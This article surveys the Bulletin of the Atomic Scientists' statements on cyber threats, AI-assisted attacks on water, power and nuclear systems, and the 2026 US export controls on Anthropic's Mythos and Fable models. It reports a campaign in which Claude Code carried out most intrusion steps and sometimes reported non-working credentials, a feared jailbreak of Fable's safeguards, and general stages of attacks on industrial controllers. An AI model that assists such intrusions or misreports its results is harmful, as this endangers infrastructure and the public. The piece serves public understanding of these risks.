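# AI, cyber operations and critical infrastructure in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists

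## The Bulletin and what its Doomsday Clock statements say about cyber threats

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists is a nonprofit American media organization that covers human-made dangers: nuclear weapons, climate change, biological threats, and other "disruptive technologies" such as artificial intelligence. Scientists and engineers from the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the first atomic bombs, founded it in 1945. More than 500,000 people read its free website each month, according to the Bulletin's *2025 Annual Report*, and 7,500 libraries carry its bimonthly magazine. Most people know it for the Doomsday Clock, introduced in 1947, on which midnight stands for global catastrophe. In January 2026 the Clock moved to 85 seconds to midnight, its closest ever.

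The Bulletin explains each setting of the Clock in a Clock statement. Since 2017 these statements have covered several quite different problems that are all called "cyber threats": stolen emails, blackouts, lies on social media, and military computers vulnerable to hackers. People who cite the Clock on cyber threats often don't distinguish between them.

### Who speaks for the Bulletin

The Bulletin's Science and Security Board sets the Clock once a year, in consultation with a Board of Sponsors that included eight Nobel laureates in 2026. In 1953 the editor, Eugene Rabinowitch, still set it alone. The board's list in *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) has seventeen people, one of whom has no vote on the setting. The chair, Daniel Holz, is a physicist, and most of the others work on nuclear policy, climate or biology. The board justifies each setting in prose, without a formula or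 probability.

John Mecklin, the Bulletin's editor-in-chief, turns the board's discussions into a written statement. The foreword to the *2020 Doomsday Clock statement* (2020) names Mecklin as the statement's writer and the board as the source of its ideas. A year earlier, the Bulletin's president, Rachel Bronson, had thanked him for blending the members' differing views into one statement, which she called "no easy feat."

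A Clock statement has the whole board's backing, but it tends to be general because every member has to accept it. In an interview, a staff member asks the questions and the expert speaks only for themselves. Outside authors and board members who publish essays under their own names also speak for themselves, though the editors work on their articles. A Clock statement establishes only that the board agreed to worry about something. For a particular hack, an essay or interview will usually be the better source, because it is more likely to contain names and mechanisms that a reader can check.

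### Basic terms

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber operation | The use of computer access to spy on, disrupt or damage someone else's systems | A spy agency copies a foreign ministry's email |
| Critical infrastructure | Systems a society depends on, such as power, water, hospitals and telecommunications | The plant that treats a city's tap water |
| Industrial control system | The computers that run physical equipment such as pumps, breakers and turbines | A controller that shuts a valve when a tank is full |
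| Pre-positioning | Gaining hidden access to a system in peacetime in order to disrupt it later | An intruder creates a spare administrator account at a power company and leaves it unused for years |
| Vulnerability | A flaw in software | A login page that accepts a blank password |
| Exploit | The code or method that takes advantage of a vulnerability | A script that searches for such pages and logs in |
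| Cyber-enabled information warfare | The use of digital networks to spread falsehood and confusion, as distinct from breaking into systems | Fake accounts tell voters that their polling place has closed |
| Threat multiplier | Something that makes other dangers worse or harder to deal with | False rumors about a vaccine during an epidemic |
| Deterrence by punishment | Discouraging an attack by threatening retaliation | A government promises to answer any blackout with sanctions |
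| Deterrence by denial | Discouraging an attack by making it unlikely to succeed | A utility keeps hand-operated switches, so a hacker cannot keep the lights off for long |

Hacking is sometimes used for something close to disinformation, as when someone steals a politician's emails and publishes them to sway an election. The board's 2017 statement dealt with that case.

### Hackers and power grids, 2017 to 2019

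In January 2017 the board moved the Clock from three minutes to midnight to two and a half, partly because of cyber operations. In *It is two and a half minutes to midnight* (2017), the board pointed to "cyber offensives and deception campaigns apparently directed by the Russian government" during the 2016 US presidential election. It was concerned about how the stolen emails and fake news affected voters. It reasoned that a misinformed electorate will choose bad policies, including on nuclear weapons and climate change.

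Later in the statement, the board wrote that skilled hackers could threaten finance, national power grids and power plants, including nuclear plants. But it included this warning in its discussion of emerging technologies, whose potentially existential dangers it described as limited for the time being. The board did not connect these threats to AI, which it discussed separately, in relation to self-driving cars and autonomous weapons.

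The board moved the clock to two minutes to midnight in 2018 mostly because of North Korea's nuclear program. On cyber threats, the Bulletin's *It is 2 minutes to midnight* (2018) kept both of the board's earlier subjects. It again described election hacking and disinformation as a danger to democracy. It also put hacking of the "Internet of Things" on a short list of technologies that already posed potential risks to global security, next to autonomous weapons and synthetic biology. "Internet of Things" normally refers to everyday devices with an internet connection, such as cameras and thermostats, but the board included the computers behind major power and financial systems. Engineers would call the ones that run power systems industrial control systems. The board recommended international protocols against using information technology to undermine public trust. For the other new technologies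 it recommended oversight bodies, singling out autonomous weapons and synthetic biology, but it made no proposal specifically for power grids.

In 2019 the clock stayed at two minutes to midnight. The Bulletin's *A new abnormal* (2019) distinguished information warfare much more sharply than before from "a cyber Armageddon that causes financial meltdown or nationwide electrical blackouts." The board called information warfare the more insidious of the two because it wears away the trust that holds societies together.

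The board still addressed blackouts later in the same text, warning that sabotage of power and financial networks could have effects "so severe as to inspire military responses, potentially involving nuclear weapons." This one sentence is the most serious claim the board made about infrastructure in these three statements. The board gave no example of such an attack and did not explain how a government would work out who was responsible or why it would respond with nuclear weapons. It only called for better international management. The sentence shows that the board was worried, but it provides little evidence that the worry is justified.

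Press coverage blurred the distinction almost immediately. Chow and Burke (2019) listed "threats of cyberattacks" among the board's reasons, alongside nuclear arms races and climate change. Air Force Times went further in its headline, *why cyberwar is contributing to a potential doomsday* (2019). But Herbert Lin, the expert quoted in that article, was arguing that hacking damages people's confidence in the institutions it hits.

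### What "threat multiplier" refers to

Lin, a cyber policy specialist at Stanford University, sat on the Science and Security Board when it wrote the 2017, 2018 and 2019 statements. In June 2019 he made the information-warfare argument under his own name in the Bulletin's magazine. Lin (2019) argues that corruption of the "information ecosystem" multiplies the two familiar existential threats, nuclear weapons and climate change. He also makes the bolder claim that cyber-enabled information warfare has become an existential threat in its own right.

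Propaganda is old, but as The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, explains, the internet lets propagandists reach people across borders instantly, cheaply and often anonymously, and anyone can publish. The board had made a similar case that January, adding that propagandists can now tailor messages to narrow groups and exploit their existing biases. It argued that at a large enough scale, a difference in quantity becomes a difference in kind. People stop sharing a set of facts, and then they can no longer reason together about a shared danger. This supports Lin's claim that information warfare multiplies other existential threats. He also makes the bolder claim that it is an existential threat itself, because it could lead to a "global information dystopia" in which logic, truth and reality no longer support democratic self-government and civilization as we know it ends. The abstract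 of *The Existential Threat From Cyber-enabled Information Warfare* on Stanford's website calls this a "realistic possibility", while the Bulletin's own summary says only "possibility."

None of this concerns attacks on critical infrastructure, which Lin and Kerr, in *On Cyber-Enabled Information Warfare and Information Operations*, place at the high end of a broad spectrum of cyber warfare. They treat information warfare as a separate subject. Lin told Charlie Mitchell (2021) of the trade publication Inside Cybersecurity that defense against false information is "more about protecting the human mind than about computers."

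The bolder claim is the weaker of the two because it depends on a broad meaning of "existential." GZERO Media's *The Fake News Atom Bomb* called it startling. In Lin's dystopia, a kind of civilization ends, but most people are presumably still alive. In 2021 the board applied a stricter test to COVID-19, declining to call it existential because the disease would not "obliterate civilization." Lin's own wording later narrowed. The Bulletin's *Congressional testimony* (2021), a report on his appearance before a House subcommittee, describes the existential threat as one to "US society and democracy."

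The board adopted only the milder claim. In January 2020 it moved the Clock to 100 seconds to midnight. The Bulletin's *2020 Doomsday Clock Statement* (2020) opens by listing two existential dangers, nuclear war and climate change, compounded by "a threat multiplier, cyber-enabled information warfare, that undercuts society's ability to respond." Seven months earlier, a board member had argued in the Bulletin that there was a third existential danger.

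Cyberattacks are often described as the Bulletin's "threat multiplier," but that is therefore wrong as a report of what the board wrote. The Bulletin's press release, *It is now 100 seconds to midnight* (2020), is clearer still, labeling the third worsening factor "cyber-based disinformation." The technology section of the 2020 statement also omits the passage on power and financial networks that the board had included in the previous two years. TechNewsWorld (2020) shows how the misreading happens. The board had complained that leaders were letting the political machinery for managing nuclear and climate risk decay, but the trade site described this as the machinery for containing "this potential cyberthreat."

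One could still make the separate argument that attacks on power grids make other threats worse, but it would need its own evidence. A blackout during a military standoff might well make the standoff more dangerous, and the board's 2019 sentence about nuclear responses lends this some support.

The 2020 statement has two passages about hacking in the ordinary sense. In one, the board recommended that the United States and Russia start talks on cyber warfare. In the other, it noted that militaries had begun to use AI in their command systems and that such systems had proved vulnerable to hacking and manipulation, so humans should keep firm control of nuclear command. This second passage concerns attacks on AI systems rather than attacks that use AI.

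On whether the multiplier is real, the Bulletin has two concrete nuclear cases, both involving Pakistan. Bronson's foreword to the 2017 statement describes a Pakistani minister who tweeted about the country's nuclear strength in reply to a fabricated news story about Israel. In the annual report for 2025, Mecklin praises an essay by Ethan Beaty that covers a fake audio clip from that year's fighting between India and Pakistan, in which a Pakistani commander seemed to declare a nuclear alert. Both cases show how a falsehood can enter a nuclear crisis, but not how much it raised the risk of war. Neither falsehood required anyone to break into a computer.

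### The phrase moves on, 2021 to 2025

The Bulletin's *2021 Doomsday Clock Statement* (2021) kept the Clock at 100 seconds to midnight but changed the threat multiplier to "the continuing corruption of the information ecosphere." This definition didn't mention warfare, and a foreign adversary was no longer essential to the idea. The main example was false information about COVID-19, much of which the board blamed on political figures and partisan media. The statement discussed cyberweapons separately, in the nuclear section, where the board complained that nobody was making a serious effort to limit cyberweapons, space weapons, missile defenses or hypersonic missiles.

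The board left the Clock at 100 seconds to midnight in 2022. It moved the Clock to 90 seconds in 2023, largely because of the war in Ukraine, and kept it there in 2024. The short summaries that the Bulletin now reprints for those three years contain nothing about cyber threats.

By January 2025, when the Clock reached 89 seconds to midnight, the Bulletin no longer included "cyber" in its threat multiplier. *Closer than ever* (2025) describes the "potent threat multiplier" as the spread of misinformation, disinformation and conspiracy theories. The board now gave AI a part in this, writing that advances in the technology were making false material easier to spread and harder to detect. The 2025 statement therefore comes close to calling AI a threat multiplier, but it does not support claims about AI-assisted hacking of a power company.

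### The January 2026 statement

The most recent statement discusses hacking the least. The word "cybersecurity" appears once, in the Bulletin's *Disruptive technologies* (2026), the section where one would expect the subject. The board lists it without comment, between autonomous systems and digital forensics, among the defense tasks to which militaries are applying AI.

The section has nine paragraphs. The paragraph with that list is mostly about AI in nuclear command, where the board fears that officers will rely too much on systems whose workings they cannot inspect. Two paragraphs cover disinformation, including deepfakes, and two more cover conflict in space and Golden Dome, the planned US missile shield.

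The rest of the statement also does not discuss cyber operations against power, water or hospitals. The Bulletin's *Sliding further down a slippery nuclear slope* (2026), its nuclear section, mentions attacks on nuclear power plants in the war in Ukraine but does not describe them as cyberattacks. The biology section covers AI that could help design pathogens. The board recommends that the United States, Russia and China discuss guidelines for military AI, above all for nuclear command. The statement also names a "threat accelerant," a term that recalls the earlier multiplier, but the board applies it to the rise of nationalistic autocracy.

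The omission is partly a matter of timing, because the board published its statement on January 27, 2026, before Anthropic's Claude Mythos and the other strongest AI hacking models of that year. It therefore does not reflect a judgment about those models. But timing does not explain why older dangers are also missing. The board had warned about hackers and power grids in 2017, 2018 and 2019, when Lin was a member. He is not on the 2026 list, and none of the biographies there gives cyber policy as a field of work. That may help explain the omission, though the Bulletin does not say how the board chooses its topics.

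## Attacks on power, water and nuclear facilities

The Clock statements warned about hackers and power grids without describing how an attack would work. The Bulletin's interviews and articles by outside authors are more specific, including a 2019 article on an intrusion at an Indian nuclear plant and a 2025 interview about Chinese hackers. An attacker who got into a water company's email would still have much more to do before they could drain its tanks, so whether AI makes such attacks more dangerous depends on which steps it makes easier.

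### The steps of an attack

Attackers usually start by breaking into the utility's office network, where employees read email and browse the web, or by finding a controller (a programmable logic controller, or PLC) connected directly to the internet, often so that a contractor can service it remotely. AI models can find flaws in software, but many utilities have much simpler problems, such as old software or a password that nobody ever set. Security experts told Sabin (2026), in *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities*, that AI cuts the time and expertise hackers need to exploit existing weaknesses but doesn't fundamentally change how they break in. Taking a controller off the internet prevents hackers from reaching it directly.

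An intruder in the office network still has to reach the industrial control systems, which many operators keep on a separate network. A controller exposed to the internet lets the attacker skip this step, which is why US officials keep telling utilities to disconnect these devices from it. The equipment is also unfamiliar to most hackers. They might once have had to buy a device or study its manuals, according to Markus Mueller of the security firm Nozomi Networks, but an AI model can now explain much of that to them. It can also map a network slowly. But industrial systems are sensitive to unexpected traffic, and even a failed attempt can disrupt them, which harms the utility and can reveal the intruder.

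To cause a physical accident, an attacker who has taken over a controller still has to know what the machine does, which change would cause harm, and whether a spare pump or a safety system would prevent it. AI could help with the planning, but those backups would still be in place.

The utility then starts to recover. In July 2026 hackers disrupted a pump at the water plant in Braham, Minnesota, a city of about 1,800 people. Noyes (2026) recounts in *America’s Water Systems Are Under Attack. We Are Not Ready* that public works crews isolated the system, restored a backup and had the plant running again in around 90 minutes. Attackers can slow recovery, for example by changing passwords, and AI might help them do so at many sites at once. But AI probably helps them less here than at any earlier step, because a crew that has a clean backup and can work the valves by hand doesn't need to outwit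 the intruder. Restoring a backup won't repair a burned-out transformer, however. The largest fears about the grid therefore depend on attacks that break equipment or keep undoing the repairs.

### Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon

The best-known case of pre-positioning is Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking operation inside American infrastructure. In the 2025 interview "Cyberstorm on the horizon," Bulletin editor Sara Goudarzi spoke with New York Times reporter David E. Sanger about Volt Typhoon and another Chinese operation, Salt Typhoon. The views in the interview are Sanger's, not the board's.

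Despite their similar names, Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon had quite different purposes. *Chinese hackers are positioning to strike U.S. critical infrastructure* (Meyer, 2024) reports that Volt Typhoon's hackers were preparing for "disruptive or destructive cyberattacks" in case a conflict broke out. Salt Typhoon was an espionage operation. Its hackers got into major US telecommunications networks, copied conversations and became able to track intelligence officers and police around the country, according to *China Is Winning the Cyberwar* in Foreign Affairs.

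Salt Typhoon did its damage when it copied conversations, while any damage from Volt Typhoon is still to come and may never happen. *Typhoons in Cyberspace*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, treats Volt Typhoon's kind of preparation as the most important change in China's behavior, because China had previously shown no sign of preparing for disruption. This preparation is good evidence of intent but weaker evidence of what China could achieve, since hidden access shows only that the early steps of an attack worked. Nobody outside the operation knows how many of those footholds lead to a controller, or how long an outage would last if someone used them.

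Neither operation shows much about AI. Investigators uncovered them in 2023 and 2024, before AI models were much use for this kind of work, so well-funded and patient hackers evidently managed without it. If AI changes anything here, it will probably matter more for groups that could not have mounted an operation like Volt Typhoon on their own.

### The 2026 attacks on controllers and utilities

In 2026 hackers went beyond pre-positioning. In April four US agencies warned of attacks on internet-connected controllers, including ones made by Rockwell Automation, in several infrastructure sectors. The EPA's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026) attributes those attacks to hackers affiliated with Iran.

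A wave of attacks on water systems followed. From July 27, utilities in at least seven states reported incidents to the FBI, according to WaterTechOnline's *FBI issues water infrastructure cyber-attack warning*. ABC News' *Minnesota water systems hit with cyberattack, state officials say* (2026) reported that hackers had targeted more than 30 systems in Minnesota, and AP's *FBI investigates as Michigan joins Minnesota in reporting cyberattacks* (2026) reported nine more in Michigan. At the time, the federal government had not verified that Iran was behind this wave, according to ES&E Magazine's *FBI, EPA warn of cyberattacks targeting PLCs at multiple U.S. water utilities*.

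The physical effects included flooding and loss of pressure, which can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes, according to the FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026). Lyngaas (2026) reported in *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge* that some utilities told customers to boil their water and switched to manual operation. Hackers also changed passwords to lock operators out, according to an alert by CISA (2026), the US civilian cybersecurity agency. But a Michigan official said that all nine systems there were operating safely, and Minnesota did not ask residents to change their drinking-water habits.

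The attackers reached dozens of systems in a few days, likely in part because several victims had similar networks set up by outside companies, according to the FBI alert. A method that worked on one network could work on the next, so an attacker wouldn't need AI to attack thirty small towns instead of one.

There is no public evidence that AI played a part in the July water attacks, but this is not an official finding that the hackers worked without it. The evidence of AI use concerns a different set of controllers, made by Siemens. *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), published in August by the NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, warns that hackers were using AI-generated scripts disguised as legitimate monitoring tools. The targets included water, energy, chemical and food companies. The agencies wrote that AI was "dramatically reducing the technical expertise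 and time required" to develop working attack tools for industrial systems.

This is stronger evidence than a laboratory test because officials were describing live activity against American equipment. But they assessed that the hackers were still preparing, studying their targets and refining their tools, probably to cause disruption later. The advisory lists equipment damage and safety incidents as possible consequences but reports no actual disruption at a Siemens site.

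Press coverage mixed up the two cases. In August Sabin wrote that the AI-generated script targeted a device that had played a key role in the water attacks, but the FBI had seen those attacks only on Rockwell controllers. Readers who combine the stories may conclude that AI-written code flooded water plants, which neither the FBI alert nor the Siemens advisory describes.

The longest reported outage of the summer was a four-day shutdown at a British power plant. Hackers backed by Iran caused it by breaking into the plant, according to a Telegraph report that Sabin summarizes. The shutdown did not affect the wider power supply. In late August the type of plant and the devices involved were still unknown, so the case provides little evidence about AI either way. Mueller had medium confidence that the same group was behind the British and American attacks.

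### How well AI models plan attacks on control systems

In October 2026 the cybersecurity company Frenos published tests of ten AI models on industrial targets. *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the researchers gave each model an objective and information about a potential target, and the model had to work out the steps to achieve the objective. They ran nearly 17,000 tests, of which 2,520 were attempts to construct a complete attack plan.

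| Models tested | Share of attempts with a successful attack plan |
|---|---|
| Three most successful models | Roughly 90% |
| Three models that Frenos considered frontier | 17.9% to 31.9% |
| Strongest foreign open-weight model | 36.2% |
| Strongest US open-weight model | 5.2% |

If Frenos divided the attempts evenly, each model had about 250, so chance can't explain a gap between 90% and 30%. The gap could come from differences in skill or from some models refusing to help. A cleverer request might overcome a refusal but not a lack of skill. Frenos didn't name the models, so outsiders can't check which explanation is right. The open-weight results matter because anyone can download such a model and run it without the developer's monitoring. The best open-weight model scored 36.2%, already above the frontier models in the second row.

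These tests measured planning, so the models did not have to break into a working water plant, adapt when a device behaved oddly, or keep an outage going while engineers tried to end it. They also started with information about the target that a real attacker would have to collect. However, Frenos used a fairly simple setup, and its co-founder Harry Thomas said a better one could have improved the results. As a security company, Frenos also has a commercial interest in the subject. Its findings fit the Siemens advisory reasonably well: AI is already useful for preparing attacks on industrial equipment, but there is less evidence that it helps with the stages closer to physical damage.

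### Nuclear plants

In 2019 the Bulletin published an article on an attack at Kudankulam, India's biggest nuclear power plant. When reports of the attack appeared on Twitter on October 27, the plant's operator at first denied it, stating that an attack on the plant's control system "is not possible." A day later it confirmed that an attack had taken place in early September (Robbins 2019, *Cyberattack Hits Indian Nuclear Plant*). The denial was partly about the control system, and nothing suggests that the hackers could operate the reactor. They had breached the administrative network and caused no critical damage, according to Stanford FSI's *An Indian Nuclear Power Plant Suffered a Cyberattack*.

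*Lessons from the cyberattack on India's largest nuclear power plant* (Campbell and Singh, 2019), written for the Bulletin by two outside authors from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, is about cyberattacks, not AI. Campbell and Singh accept that the intrusion seemed limited to business networks and that reactor operations were reportedly unaffected. But they object to the operator's reassurance, which relied on an air gap, the separation of the computers that run the plant from those connected to the internet. They reply that air gaps have failed before, at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio in 2003 and even in classified US military systems in 2008. Staff also undo them, for example by charging personal phones from USB ports in reactor control rooms.

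They are right about air gaps. They also count over 20 known cyber incidents at nuclear facilities since 1990, which is less alarming than it first sounds, because it is less than one a year worldwide and includes software bugs and badly tested updates as well as deliberate attacks. Operators have reasons to keep quiet about such incidents, so the true number may well be higher. But even a complete list of intrusions would not show how many could have led to an accident.

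Chatham House, a British think tank, discusses several of the same cases. At Davis-Besse, a computer worm got in by accident through an IT consultant's infected device. In 2014 hackers stole blueprints and employees' personal details from South Korea's nuclear operator, but the government said the hackers never reached the control systems. Of these cases, only Stuxnet, a worm discovered in 2010, proved that code can wreck nuclear equipment, as it made centrifuges at Iran's Natanz site spin until they broke. However, Natanz is a uranium enrichment site, not a power reactor, and the alleged attackers were the United States and Israel.

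Chatham House concludes that there is "only a small possibility" of a cyber operation causing a meltdown or a significant release of radiation, because plants have redundant safety features, such as backup cooling, that would still work after an attacker had interfered with one system. A reactor shutdown is more plausible, as is trouble cooling stored nuclear material after a loss of outside power. A shutdown could also destabilize a grid that relies on the plant.

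Ramana and Borja (2020) sound far more worried. In *The Computer Infection of Kudankulam and its Implications*, they write that the attack points to "new pathways to severe accidents" with widespread fallout. Their article appeared in The India Forum, though it is easy to confuse with the Bulletin's article on the same event. They disagree with Chatham House less than it seems. They stress how bad an accident could be, with contamination over thousands of square kilometers or more, but Chatham House also says the consequences could be very significant, and neither puts a number on the likelihood. The Kudankulam breach is little help in estimating it, because the breach never tested the safety features on which Chatham House bases its judgment.

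In its analysis, Chatham House mentions AI only as something that might make hacking tools cheaper and more accessible to criminals, and gives more attention to the design of new reactors. Older plants often run on rare, custom-built control systems that few outsiders understand. That obscurity is an unreliable defense, and AI that can explain unfamiliar equipment weakens it further. Small modular reactors will use more standard software, and their owners may want to run several of them remotely, which can rule out an air gap. But their designers can build in security from the start. War could also weaken the usual protections. At Ukraine's Russian-occupied Zaporizhzhia plant, where staffing has been reduced, a cyber operation combined with a physical attack could overwhelm the people on site.

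### What a $100 billion blackout would take

The most feared result of an attack on the power grid is a long blackout across much of a country. As of March 2026, the United States had avoided any large-scale breach of its grid, but a senior energy official said the threat was escalating and that the grid's expansion was giving attackers more targets (McDonnell, 2026, *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks*).

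The most useful test of the larger fear is GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, from a research institute that studies the governance of AI. It starts from a cyberattack that does $100 billion in economic damage and works out how big the blackout would have to be. The answer is around 100 million people without power for roughly a week:

100 million people × 7 days = 700 million person-days

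That comes to about $143 in damage for each person for each day. For comparison, the usual figures for the blackout that hackers caused in Ukraine in December 2015 are about 225,000 customers for up to six hours:

225,000 customers × 0.25 days = 56,250 customer-days, at most

The hypothetical attack is about 12,000 times as large, but the comparison is rough because one customer is often a household. With two or three people per customer, the ratio falls to about 4,000 to 6,000, and it rises if many customers got their power back in under six hours. GovAI says its scenario is four orders of magnitude (10,000 times) larger than any recorded cyberattack on a grid, which is consistent with the Ukrainian figures.

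A big gap in scale doesn't prove that something is impossible, so GovAI examined whether attackers could cause such a blackout by physically damaging critical equipment or by setting off and sustaining a cascade of failures. It found no single technical obstacle to either method. Attackers were limited instead by their capacity to coordinate many different skills in attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets. If they lacked only one piece of knowledge, an AI model could suddenly make the attack possible by supplying it, but the capacity to coordinate is harder to provide in a single answer.

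This constraint may not last. Developers are building AI agents to plan and coordinate many tasks at once, and the July water attacks show that hackers can already reach dozens of targets that share a weakness. Those targets were small, though, and at least in Braham the damage lasted less than two hours. The Frenos tests did not measure anything like a national blackout, which would require attackers to succeed against many large and varied sites and stay ahead of repair crews for a week.

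GovAI concludes that the $100 billion scenario is a poor trigger for costly safety measures aimed specifically at it. An AI system that let low-skilled attackers black out 100 million people would probably be even more dangerous in other areas. The most capable states may already be able to cause such a blackout without AI, and the threat of retaliation seems to deter them outside a war. GovAI suggests watching instead for $10 billion attacks, which look qualitatively easier. If damage rises in proportion to lost power, such an attack would leave ten million people without electricity for a week, still hundreds of times the loss in Ukraine in 2015.

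## AI models that find and exploit software flaws, and attempts to restrict them

The hackers who disrupted American water systems in July 2026 targeted controllers that anyone could reach over the internet. The newest AI models can do the harder work of finding unknown flaws in software that millions of people use and writing code to exploit them. In June 2026 the US government tried to keep two of these models away from foreigners. Justin Sherman, an outside author, responded in the Bulletin that such models don't fit traditional export controls.

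### Why attackers and defenders want the same model

A model looks for flaws by reading a program's code, or by running the program with odd inputs until it malfunctions. This work is the same whether the person asking wants to repair the program or break into it. Even building an exploit has a defensive use, because defenders can use it to confirm that the flaw is real and that a fix (a patch) works. *‘Dangerous’ AI Models Are Coming No Matter What* reports that Anthropic acknowledged both uses when it launched its latest Claude models.

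The outcome depends on whether users install a patch before attackers exploit the flaw. Releasing a patch also tells attackers where to look, since they can compare the old version of the program with the new one. The numbers in this example are only illustrative, and count from the day of the patch's release:

| Situation | Attackers have an exploit | Last user installs the patch | Days of exposure |
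|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | Day 20 | Day 30 | 10 |
| AI speeds up attackers only | Day 1 | Day 30 | 29 |
| AI also speeds up installation | Day 1 | Day 3 | 2 |

Defenders gain little from writing patches faster if nobody installs them faster. A hospital may wait weeks until it can safely restart its machines to install them. Defenders do best when they find and patch a flaw before any attacker knows it exists, and a model that searches old code cheaply gives them more chances to do so.

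*The Hackening* (Mowshowitz 2026) describes an October 2026 case in which several groups using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol found a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language behind a large share of the world's websites. The flaw let an attacker take over the computer running an unpatched site. The plan was to distribute the patch before announcing the flaw, but the secrecy broke down more than six hours early. Dan Lorenc, who decided to release corrected versions ahead of schedule, wrote that one of the original researchers had told his team that something was coming in PHP. His team found the same flaw independently that night. A hostile team with a similar model could probably have found it from the same tip.

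### The 2025 espionage campaign and Claude Mythos

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to attack about thirty organizations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic said the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, and people stepped in at only four to six decision points in each attack. The hackers broke into a few of the targets. They relied mostly on standard, freely available hacking tools, and Claude sometimes reported login details that didn't work.

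The campaign showed that a model could carry out most of an intrusion, but not that it could invent a new kind. The percentages come from Anthropic alone, which could watch the hackers only because they were using its servers rather than an open-weight model.

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and restricted access to it because of its hacking ability. Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The UK's AI Security Institute then tested the model on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The model completed the attack in three of ten attempts, but the simulation had no defenders trying to stop it.

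Outside contributors to the Bulletin soon began writing about Mythos. Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026) open *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* with the model's restricted release, then argue that governance must change because AI is changing the risks from biological and nuclear weapons. The article doesn't analyze hacking, but it is a sign of how quickly a hacking model became a standard example of dangerous AI.

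*AI can now power every stage of a cyberattack* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that by July, researchers had found hackers using AI to identify flaws, generate commands and carry out parts of intrusions. AI can be useful at every stage without running a whole attack by itself, so the headline is easy to overinterpret.

### The June 2026 directive

Anthropic's next models were Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, a toned-down public version with safeguards against misuse for hacking. On June 12, the US government directed the company to suspend access to both for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States." The directive covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

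Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available. In theory, Americans were still allowed to use the two models, but Froman treats the order as a de facto ban in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*.

The government was concerned about a possible "jailbreak," a way around the safeguards that stop Fable from helping hackers. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior administration official also blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to that concern, which had damaged the government's trust in the company. There is a reasonable argument for the controls, because Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release in April. If Fable's safeguards failed, anyone abroad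 with an account might get some of the same abilities two months later.

Anthropic replied that the directive contained no details of the security concern. It said it had seen a demonstration of the technique, which found a few minor flaws that were already public, and that other available models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. The company said testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable's safeguards without finding a way to unlock a wide range of hacking abilities, though it conceded that perfect resistance is probably impossible for any model. Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, but its claim about other models was specific enough for rivals and researchers to check.

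Many security professionals also objected, and a group of them published an open letter on June 14. AI Village, a community of AI security researchers, says in *On Fable and Export Controls* that it helped draft the letter. AI Village accepted that governments may regulate their companies but wanted a more grounded and transparent process. The signatories thought the order could help America's adversaries more than it helped America, according to ABC News' *Trump administration urged to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (2026).

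Katie Moussouris, founder of Luta Security, argued that developers can't remove a model's ability to find flaws without making it worse at fixing bugs and checking patches. She expected many foreign and open-weight models to match Fable and Mythos within months, and US export controls can't reach those models.

These two objections are in tension. If attackers could easily find an equally good model elsewhere, so could defenders, and the ban did them little harm. If Fable and Mythos were much better than the alternatives, defenders lost something valuable, but so did any foreign hackers who had been using them. The critics' best answer is that attackers can switch tools more easily than defenders. A bank has to approve a new supplier and may refuse to use a Chinese model, while a criminal can download one the same day. This is plausible, but the letter came two days into the ban, so its claim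 about the harm was a prediction.

The government eased its restrictions in stages. Ruwitch and Simon (2026) reported for NPR, in *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model*, that by June 27 the government had partly lifted the ban on Mythos 5 but still controlled which companies could use it, and that OpenAI had agreed to let officials screen the users of its own new model. The Commerce Department then lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and access began returning on July 1, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Fable 5 returned that day on Anthropic's own platforms, including Claude Code, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*. Kanchwala reports in *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 After US Lifts Export Curbs* that Anthropic had added a classifier,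 a program that screens requests, to block attempts to build exploits.

The ban lasted 19 days, too short to keep the technology from anyone for long, but it got the government a new safeguard. In October, Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, was still recommending export controls to keep AI labs in line (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). That purpose is different from denying a technology to foreign hackers.

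### Sherman's case against export controls on software

Sherman, who runs the research firm Global Cyber Strategies, argues in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* (2026) that controls on "intangible, digital goods like software and data" have historically fared far worse than controls on physical goods. The Bulletin published the essay on June 28, three days before access returned.

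*Export Controls and Intangible Goods*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that customs officers can open a crate of computer chips but can't do the same with a file that crosses a border online. Smugglers get around physical controls too, but they have to move every chip, while one leaked copy of a program can supply everyone. The paper doesn't conclude that control is hopeless, and notes that some data, such as medical records, is easier to control than anything open-source.

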